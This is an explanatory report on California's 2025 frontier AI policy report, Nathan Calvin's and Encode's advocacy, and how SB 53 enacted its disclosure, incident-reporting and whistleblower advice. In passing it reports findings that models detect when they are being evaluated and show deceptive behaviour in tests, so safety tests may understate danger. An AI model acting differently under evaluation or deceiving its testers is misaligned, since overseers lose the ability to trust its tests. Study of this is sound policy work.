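# Nathan Calvin on the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy

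## Why did California commission the report, and what did it recommend?

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is a study of how a state might govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A group of experts wrote it at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, releasing a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025. They argued for more public disclosure by AI developers, outside checks on developers' safety claims, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier models that, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), builds on the report.

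Nathan Calvin, who publicly welcomed the draft, is general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that works on AI policy and co-sponsored SB 53. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it. Calvin had earlier worked on Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the bill whose failure led to the report. According to Encode's staff page *Nathan Calvin*, he was then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and led its collaboration with Encode and with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Fortune (2024) reported that Encode, then called Encode Justice, co-sponsored that bill too.

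### SB 1047 and the veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

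The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, or used one for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations defining which models the law covered. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent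 of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its scope. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. Wiener pointed out the tension between these objections in a California State Senate press release, saying that the Governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

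Newsom still supported regulation in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he refused to accept a measure "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of what the systems can do and how fast that is changing, on which the state could base its rules. Wiener rejected any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

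### The Working Group and its two versions

Newsom commissioned such a study on the day of the veto. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office named three people to help lead it: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of UC Berkeley's college of computing and data science. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

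Li was already a strong critic of SB 1047 when she was chosen. Less than two months before the veto, she argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that the bill would make developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee, and she called its threshold arbitrary. She also argued that its "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models that someone else might turn off, which would harm academic research. The version that passed three weeks after her article limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's own control. Li wrote that she was not against AI legislation and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

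In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) said it would publish a draft for public comment and deliver a final report to the Governor and the Legislature by summer 2025. The work would be the scholarship of the three leads and would not represent their institutions' views. The Working Group released the draft on 18 March 2025, and the California Governor's Office publicised the invitation to comment in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). Comments closed on 8 April. The Working Group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

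When the final version came out in June, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the report as part of California's response. The Working Group had added a fuller discussion of how state and federal rules fit together and, more important for the later debate, several paragraphs on risk. It wrote that, since March, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices make progress towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that the evidence behind concerns about loss of control had grown too.

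Much of this evidence came from the developers. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Working Group also cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and findings that models can often tell when they are being evaluated, in which case a safety test may understate the danger. Some of the company documents it cited date from late February, before the draft, so not all of the evidence was new. The Working Group said the deceptive behaviour seen in tests was benign for now but could be a sign of later harm.

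### Evidence before harm

The Working Group started from what it called the "evidence dilemma", following an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A legislature that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, but if it waits for proof, a sudden jump in capability may make the harm impossible to prevent. The evidence on scams, biased outputs and privacy violations was already firm in 2025. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but partial, and some experts thought such harms were decades away while others thought they could arise within months.

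The Working Group had two replies to the dilemma. The first was that evidence for policy can include simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. For example, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The second was to favour rules that produce evidence. A duty to disclose test results is useful even to a legislator who doubts that the risks are serious, because the results help in judging those risks.

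The Working Group bases much of its argument on three historical cases. The first is the internet, whose designers built its protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning of weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, but governments still responded to individual incidents and didn't address the network's structure. By the time the network was commercial, the flaws had become very expensive to remove. The Working Group concluded from this that early design choices persist and that policy can shape them only for a short time.

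Tobacco and oil companies hid what they knew about the harm their products caused. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The truth came out largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately but told the public that the science was speculative. In both cases the firms knew more than anyone outside, and the Working Group argued that independent assessment would have given governments the facts sooner. It balanced these cases with pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation did not stop an industry from thriving.

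Some commenters objected to comparing AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies publish safety frameworks and test results and the others never did. The Working Group said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and it kept the cases. The cases are adequate evidence that companies can hide a hazard they have measured and that the delay harms the public. They are weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have forced the companies to reveal what they knew. The closest test was the one-line warning on American cigarette packets from 1966, and the Working Group itself says the tobacco companies lobbied for that line in place of something stronger.

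The Working Group therefore recommended a policy of "trust but verify." Developers understand their models best, so the state should rely on their expertise and have them disclose how they manage risk. But a company discloses only what it knows and chooses to report, and it has commercial reasons to look safe. Others need to be able to check its claims through independent testing, employees who can speak up without losing their jobs, and records of what goes wrong after release.

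### Disclosure and outside testing

The Working Group wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire training data, assess and reduce risk, protect unreleased models from theft, and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for information about what developers do to reduce them, and 15 percent for downstream impact. The Working Group also wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and what it forbade them to reveal.

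The Working Group clearly favored disclosure, preferably to the public rather than to officials alone, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to find harms. It was much less clear about how disclosure should work, and specified no documents, deadlines or penalties. It mentioned that disclosure to a smaller audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor, "may be appropriate", and suggested that companies which host models could publish periodic figures on how those models are used. It also noted that a compulsory rule is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covers plain facts and does not burden companies unduly.

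In response to the objection that disclosure endangers trade secrets, security or innovation, the Working Group argued that the industry could still become more transparent without sacrificing any of them. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, and their competitors already know some of it. This argument is plausible for general accounts of safety practices but weaker for details of a specific vulnerability, where the Working Group itself advised care and advance notice to those who can fix the flaw.

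The Working Group used its firmest language on third-party risk assessment, which it called "essential". It distinguished outside evaluators from a developer's own staff and paid contractors. Outsiders are far more numerous and more varied, and they have no commercial tie to the result. They often face legal obstacles. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research on their models, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The Working Group favoured a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith research like the one that security testers have in computing, and pointed to a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one. It also wanted a channel for sharing reports of flaws, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

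The report discusses auditing as a lesson of its historical cases and as a way to harmonise risk evaluations across companies, but none of its recommendations would require developers to hire an auditor. Risk assessments also differ from audits. A researcher who probes a model for dangerous abilities tests whether the model is safe, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. Commenters had warned that outside evaluation was an immature field with no agreed standards. That would be a reason for caution about a mandate, but the Working Group did not cite it as one. In July 2025, however, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, described a proposed requirement for annual audits as implementing the Working Group's recommendations on third-party assessments.

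### Whistleblowers and incident reports

The Working Group treated whistleblower protection as part of transparency and as one of the things that make verification possible. On the details, it mostly listed choices for policymakers. Existing protections tend to cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The Working Group therefore wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They would also need to decide who receives reports and through what channels.

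Whether to protect contractors is one of these open choices. The Working Group called it a central question. It said wider coverage might strengthen accountability, but developers might then need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. It did not say which consideration weighs more. SB 1047 had counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on critical risk. The Working Group strengthened its treatment of people who are not employees between the draft and the final version, but still did not recommend that the law cover them. It deliberately left out enforcement and the effect of non-disclosure agreements.

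The Working Group gave more definite advice on adverse event reporting. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report the unexpected effects of drugs and vaccines to a government agency. An AI version would collect reports of harm after a system's release, including kinds of harm that regulators had not anticipated. The Working Group recommended that government run it, and that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also recommended defining reportable events narrowly at first and widening the definition as reports come in, because in systems that start too broadly, trivial reports obscure the important ones. Reports would be shared with the agencies that have expertise in the relevant field.

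The Working Group also made some more tentative suggestions. Agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies, and developers that test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some reporting. The exemption fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, because the reporting system is meant to catch problems that testing missed. The Working Group acknowledged practical difficulties. People underreport even when the law requires them to report, and reviewing the reports can be expensive. The federal programme for mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

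### Thresholds and liability

The last recommendations address Newsom's complaint about scope. A threshold is a simple rule for deciding which companies or models a law covers. The Working Group compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of making the model, the model's measured abilities, and its impact (such as its number of users). Its general recommendation was to match the threshold to the law's purpose and to give someone the power to update both the cutoff and the kind of measure as the technology changes.

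The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was more specific about what to avoid. Ordinary measures of company size are a poor guide, because a small firm such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Legislators should not rely solely on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because it is a weak proxy for risk, it does not reflect how people use a model, and newer models gain much of their ability from computing done after training. If used at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

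The Working Group called thresholds based on measured risk and actual impact promising, and these measures are closer to what a legislator cares about. But a developer can estimate compute before training, whereas test results are available only after training and impact is known only after release, so neither kind of threshold can easily trigger duties that apply during training. The Working Group's discussion partly answers the veto message, but it doesn't show that a better threshold than compute was ready for use. The Working Group also described SB 1047 as having used a monetary cost threshold, but the bill required a model to exceed both a cost and a compute figure.

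The report has very little on liability, the question of who pays when a model causes harm. The Working Group observed that courts fill the gap when legislatures do not act, that secrecy cost the tobacco companies dearly in litigation, and that a developer with open and verified safety practices may face fewer lawsuits. It mentioned insurance in passing as an incentive. It proposed no standard of liability and no immunity for developers, and it added a note that the safe harbour was for researchers only. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) had included comments on liability and insurance, but the closest item in the Working Group's own list of changes to the draft is the clarification about the safe harbour. Li had put liability first among her objections to SB 1047, which may explain why the report has so little on it, though there may be other causes.

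The Working Group did not endorse any bill in the report. It cited SB 1047 as an earlier attempt to make safety practices public and as an example of a threshold, but did not say whether Newsom should have signed it.

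## What did Calvin say about the report, and how did advocates use it?

Calvin's own comments on the report are limited to a few sentences in two Encode press releases. His other public remarks in 2025 were about SB 53 and its opponents, though in August he also signed a joint letter that discusses the report in detail.

Encode (2025) issued the first release on 18 March, the day the Working Group published its draft. Calvin called the draft "a great starting point to build more transparency and accountability for a safer future". He said Encode supported its "clear emphasis on proactive transparency, accountability, and public oversight", and that Californians "deserve to know" what the largest AI companies were doing about serious risks to public safety. He did not single out any recommendation or say what he thought the draft lacked.

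Calvin does not seem to have commented separately on the final version of 17 June. It is unclear whether Encode sent comments on the draft to the Working Group.

His second statement came on 9 July, when Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 to include some of the Working Group's recommendations. In a release that day, Encode (2025) quoted Calvin as "thrilled to co-sponsor legislation that builds off the Working Group's insights". He said the bill also codifies "the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies" and shows that "Californians do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety". Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. Calvin was therefore basing the bill on both the report and the companies' own promises. The promises help an advocate in a way the report does not, because a company can hardly call a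 duty unreasonable after promising to do much the same thing.

Calvin made a similar point to TechCrunch that day. He said that having companies explain their safety measures to the public and government "feels like a bare minimum, reasonable step to take", and that Encode and others had been talking about these concerns "for a while" (Zeff, 2025, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*).

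At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 16 July, where each side could call only two main witnesses, Calvin gave just his name, his organisation and his support for the bill. The transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), is from CalMatters, a California news outlet with a database of legislative testimony. CalMatters also lists him as a speaker on SB 53 on 1 July, eight days before Wiener announced the new provisions.

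In the newsletter Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described opponents who had fought SB 1047 over liability and were now complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Calvin told the newsletter around the start of September.

### Encode's headline and other readings of the draft

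In the headline of its March release, Encode went further than Calvin did, stating that the draft's recommendations on "3rd Party Auditing and Whistleblower Protections" included key provisions of SB 1047.

The report does cover whistleblowers, as SB 1047 did, but this claim overstates the similarity, because the Working Group mostly listed options while SB 1047 set out protections.

The claim about auditing is harder to defend, since the Working Group did not recommend the compulsory audits that SB 1047 would have imposed. In its release, Encode credits the draft with calling for "supplementary verification mechanisms" and gives third-party auditing as an example, but the example is not part of the quotation. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, was more careful in the same release. He argued that transparency "coupled with third-party auditing" could lead companies to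 compete on safety, without attributing that idea to the draft.

Others read the draft quite differently. Of the reactions CalMatters collected the day it came out, the sharpest was from Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored three bills the year before to protect voters from AI. He thought the draft mainly urged California to wait and see, gave lawmakers little direction, and could slow down bills on already documented harms. He wanted the final version to contain recommendations that a legislature could act on.

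Koji Flynn-Do, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which later co-sponsored SB 53, took almost the opposite message from the same text. He said the draft was right that the time for regulating AI might soon run out, and he was pleased to see safety protocols and testing in it. "I think there's something for people on both sides," he said. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted "more specific proposals", meaning statements of what companies should do and which regulations should pass. He had signed an open letter, which the draft cites, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

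Mehta Stein and Kokotajlo were right that the draft gave few instructions, and the final version was not much more specific. The criticism that the report favored waiting is weaker, because the Working Group used historical cases to argue against delay. In its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, interpreted the final version as a persuasive argument for regulating now.

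Part of the industry also liked the draft. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the Working Group for carefully surveying existing laws and regulators, which she thought would help the state avoid duplicate rules. But her association opposed SB 53 at the July hearing and again in September. Everyone could approve of the draft partly because it committed them to so little, so their approval didn't reliably predict who would support a bill based on it.

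### The argument from the Governor's own experts

Advocates used the report mainly to answer Newsom's veto. They argued that Newsom had accepted in 2024 that the risks were real but wanted rules based on expert evidence. He then chose the experts himself, including one who had campaigned against SB 1047, and they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Advocates concluded that a bill enacting these measures would give the Governor what he had asked for, and that vetoing it would mean rejecting advice he had commissioned.

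Wiener's argument was more modest at first. A week after the draft came out, he told a Senate committee that SB 53 consisted of two parts of SB 1047 that Newsom had not criticised: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. He did not cite the Working Group, but a witness did. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, said the Working Group had "recently confirmed" that employees who see dangerous capabilities need legal protection to report them. This overstated the Working Group's position, which was that policymakers should consider such protection.

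Wiener had already told CalMatters that his office was deciding which of the draft's recommendations to add to the bill. He waited for the final version, and in July he told the Assembly committee that Newsom had made clear that "the risks that we had identified in SB 1047 were real" and had convened leading experts, including one of that bill's most vocal opponents (presumably Li). He said their report contained "a number of very solid policy recommendations", and "we then incorporated them into SB53".

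His co-sponsors made the same case in Encode's July release. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said the bill included "safety and transparency protections recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission". Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said the report had "underscored the growing consensus for the importance of transparency" about the largest developers' safety practices, and that SB 53 "ensures exactly that".

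The most detailed version is the joint letter of 7 August to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Encode (2025) published. Calvin, Olle, Woodside and 31 others signed it, Kokotajlo among them. They wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matched four of its recommendations to provisions of the bill:

- On disclosure of risks and safeguards, the bill would have large developers write, publish and follow safety protocols.
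- On tests before a model's release, it would make them publish the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- On adverse event reporting, it would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and let the public send in reports too.
- On whistleblowers, it would protect employees who report evidence of catastrophic risk.

The match is close on incident reporting and looser on the other points. Requiring a company to follow its published protocol goes further than requiring it to disclose its practices. On whistleblowers, the letter presents an option offered by the Working Group as a recommendation.

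The co-sponsors claimed less about audits in their August letter than Encode had in its March headline. The bill still required audits starting in 2030, and the letter mentions this requirement at the beginning. But none of the four recommendations listed in the letter concerns auditing, and the letter does not attribute the requirement to the Working Group. The letter is therefore closer to the report's text than the headline was.

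The letter quotes the report more selectively on which developers the bill should cover. It quotes the Working Group's advice that the state should be able to revise its thresholds, and notes that the bill would let the Attorney General do so. It does not quote the advice against relying on training compute alone, though it describes the bill's reach almost entirely in terms of compute. It also quotes nothing from the report in support of CalCompute. When Olle defended CalCompute before the Assembly committee, she relied on the Little Hoover Commission, a separate state advisory body that had made public computing its top recommendation on AI.

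A more basic weakness in the advocates' argument is that the Working Group endorsed no bill. The advocates admitted this in the joint letter, and Senator Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* admits it too. Experts who recommend disclosure have not necessarily approved a particular set of deadlines, penalties and definitions, which are what companies and legislators mostly argue about. Whistleblower protection was also in SB 53 before the draft report appeared, so the report could support that part of the bill but could not have been its source.

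Advocates' claims about the report varied in strength by speaker and occasion. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who testified for the bill in July, said the Working Group had "called for immediate action", although it had set no timetable. In September Wiener told the Assembly committee that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). After the bill passed, his office went further in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, announcing that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the Working Group, though "aspects" seems the fairest of these descriptions.

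Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 in committee in July but told Wiener to go back to Governor Newsom's message and make sure he could support the bill. In September the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the Governor's working group had backed up the whistleblower provisions. The committee then passed the bill 12 to 1. It is hard to say how much the report contributed to the vote, because Wiener had also negotiated substantial changes with the Governor's staff and with industry.

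### The case against the bill

The bill's opponents quoted the Governor too. In July, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, told the Assembly committee that a developer's size is a poor proxy for the risk its models pose, and that Newsom had raised this problem in his veto. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would cover all of a company's models once it crossed the compute threshold, including small, low-risk ones. These objections are hard for the advocates to dismiss, because the Working Group had also warned against using company size or compute as a simple measure of risk. The Governor could therefore have found support in the report for either side.

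Both trade groups said that detailed disclosure could expose security weaknesses, and TechNet added that it could reveal trade secrets. Wiener replied that companies could redact what they published. That deals with trade secrets fairly well, but it lets each company decide, at least initially, what the public may see. CalChamber also wanted enforcement to focus on material violations and to give companies a chance to correct mistakes before facing a penalty, so that nobody would be liable for an honest paperwork error.

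Daylami argued that nobody understands the technology better than its developers and that a new auditing industry would not make it safer. The Working Group had also made the first point, but it still wanted outside checks. Her argument is stronger against compliance auditors than against outside checks in general.

OpenAI made the broadest complaint, about a patchwork of state laws, in an August letter to Newsom. In its account of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. It compared the danger to the California Environmental Quality Act, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. It also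 asked the state to spare smaller developers from duplicate rules.

Wiener accepted part of this. He told the Assembly committee in September that a single federal rule would be ideal, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and he would not wait for it. The Working Group also preferred disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials alone, and OpenAI's proposal did not ensure it. Companies that sign the European code must write safety frameworks, but according to Transformer they do not have to publish them in full. The federal agreement that OpenAI cited as its own was for testing models' national security capabilities. A company could have met either condition and still told Californians much less than SB 53 would require.

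Not every developer sided with OpenAI. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported on 10 September that AI companies opposed the bill as a first step towards heavier regulation, but Anthropic's representative registered support at the hearing the next day. By then Wiener had dropped the audit requirement and made other concessions. CalChamber thanked him, but it and three other trade associations still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Their continued opposition gives some support to Calvin's remark that certain opponents would never be happy, though the remark does not answer their point about thresholds.

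On 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin posted a thread accusing OpenAI of "trying to gut the bill" with the proposal on federal agreements in its letter. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the thread in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin also said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI, issued in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief in that case supporting some of Musk's arguments. One request in the subpoena covered all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin called this intimidation. He said in Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had kept quiet until the signing so that the dispute would not overshadow the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and that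 such wording is standard in subpoenas. "We did not oppose SB53," he wrote, describing OpenAI's comments as an effort to harmonise the bill with other standards.

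## Which of the report's recommendations became law in SB 53?

SB 53 turned the report's advice on public disclosure and incident reporting into law, and it protects some whistleblowers. It does not require anyone outside a company to check its safety claims. An earlier version would have required annual audits, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes.

### How the bill changed

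The bill was much narrower at first. An entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), describes the version from 5 March, almost two weeks before the draft report. That version had two parts: a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and a ban on retaliation against people who disclose AI risks. The bill still had only those parts in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that some advocates of AI safety rules were disappointed that Wiener had left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May.

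Wiener added the rules on disclosure and incidents on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Eight days later the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill with amendments he had accepted, most of which made it stricter. The amendments added annual audits, a 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents and specific penalties, but also exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

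LegiScan's record of the bill's progress, *CA SB53* (2025), lists two more sets of amendments, on 2 and 5 September. Together they removed the audits and weakened several other provisions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a new analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the amendments were meant to "address opposition concerns". The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

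The table compares the Working Group's main advice with the July bill, including the committee's amendments, and with the signed law.

| The Working Group's advice | July bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how the company manages risk | Publish and implement a safety and security protocol | Publish and comply with a frontier AI framework |
| Disclose tests done before release | Publish the results and the reasons for releasing the model | Publish summaries of assessments and results |
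| Disclose outside testers' access, independence and restrictions | Required | Only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Oversee models used inside the company | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Have outsiders assess risk | Annual compliance audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Give outside researchers a safe harbour | None | None |
| Consider protecting more kinds of whistleblower report | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk, may report such risk | Only employees with certain safety duties may report such risk |
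| Require incident reports from developers and invite them from users | Reports to the Attorney General | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Give someone the power to update thresholds | Attorney General may change them | Department of Technology may recommend changes |
| Disclose how the company acquires training data | Not required | Not required |

### What developers must publish

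SB 53 places its strictest duties on large frontier developers. The signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents.

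The law sets no safety standard, so each company chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework. The company must then comply with that framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The July text of the bill required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol, and the final text in September made the duty more explicit by adding "comply with". A company may still change its framework, even to a weaker one, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

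A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and can include it in the system card that companies already issue. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The July bill would have required the company to publish the results themselves and explain its decision to release the model. The co-sponsors wrote in a letter that the duty to explain came directly from the Working Group's wish to see how developers justify safety decisions. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, still included the letter, although the bill no longer contained that duty.

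The rules on internal use changed more. A model can pose risks before its release, while only the company's staff use it. The July bill would have made developers publish their assessments of those risks. The law instead requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. CalChamber and two other trade associations still objected, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. Keeping the summaries confidential addresses part of that concern but departs from the Working Group's general preference for public disclosure.

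### The audits that Wiener dropped

In July the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called auditing a key element of the report that the bill did not yet address. They cited the Working Group's case for third-party risk assessment and added that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty.

The staff accepted that few qualified AI auditors existed, so they proposed delaying the audit requirement until 2030. They also argued that government should encourage a useful market that would not grow by itself.

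From then on, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and identified any passage too unclear to determine compliance. The developer would have had to provide the necessary materials and keep the full report for five years, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary.

These compliance audits would have carried out only part of the Working Group's advice, since they would not have tested how dangerous the models were. But their check for unclear passages would have been valuable, because a company that must obey its own framework has a reason to write it vaguely. The law now does not require an independent auditor to point out vague passages.

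On third-party assessment, the final law requires only disclosure. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its transparency report must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

The September amendments also removed a provision of the July bill that matched the Working Group's recommendation almost exactly, and more closely than the audits did. It would have required developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could reveal. Under the law, the public may learn that outsiders tested a model without learning whether they had enough time to find problems.

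### Which workers can report a risk

The July bill would have protected employees who reported a catastrophic risk, as well as contractors, unpaid advisers and board members involved in managing such risks. The signed law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law also omits the July bill's ban on contracts that stop outside evaluation firms from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities.

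In July, CalChamber objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause problems later over who counts as an employee. It suggested protecting contractors through a separate category of "covered person" that included both employees and contractors. The final text has a separate category but leaves contractors out. By September, CalChamber and its allies were arguing against any special whistleblower rules for AI companies.

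The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that the main cuts to these protections came between 2 and 5 September. When it asked Wiener's office who had been involved, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Two groups that had supported earlier versions criticised the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the narrower scope threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

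Their complaint about scope is fair, but Rosenberg overstates the burden of proof, since the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. The Public Press also overstates the law's limits by reporting that SB 53 protects only employees in safety roles and, unless they predict a catastrophe, only after harm has occurred. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for violations of its own rules. An engineer with no safety duties is therefore protected if she reports that her company broke its framework or concealed an incident. The Public Press also wrote that the Working Group had recommended protecting contractors, but the Working Group left that question open.

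*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identifies the gap more precisely as dangers that break no law, the problem the Working Group had raised. LawAI considers the protection for covered employees who report such dangers an important advance, but finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

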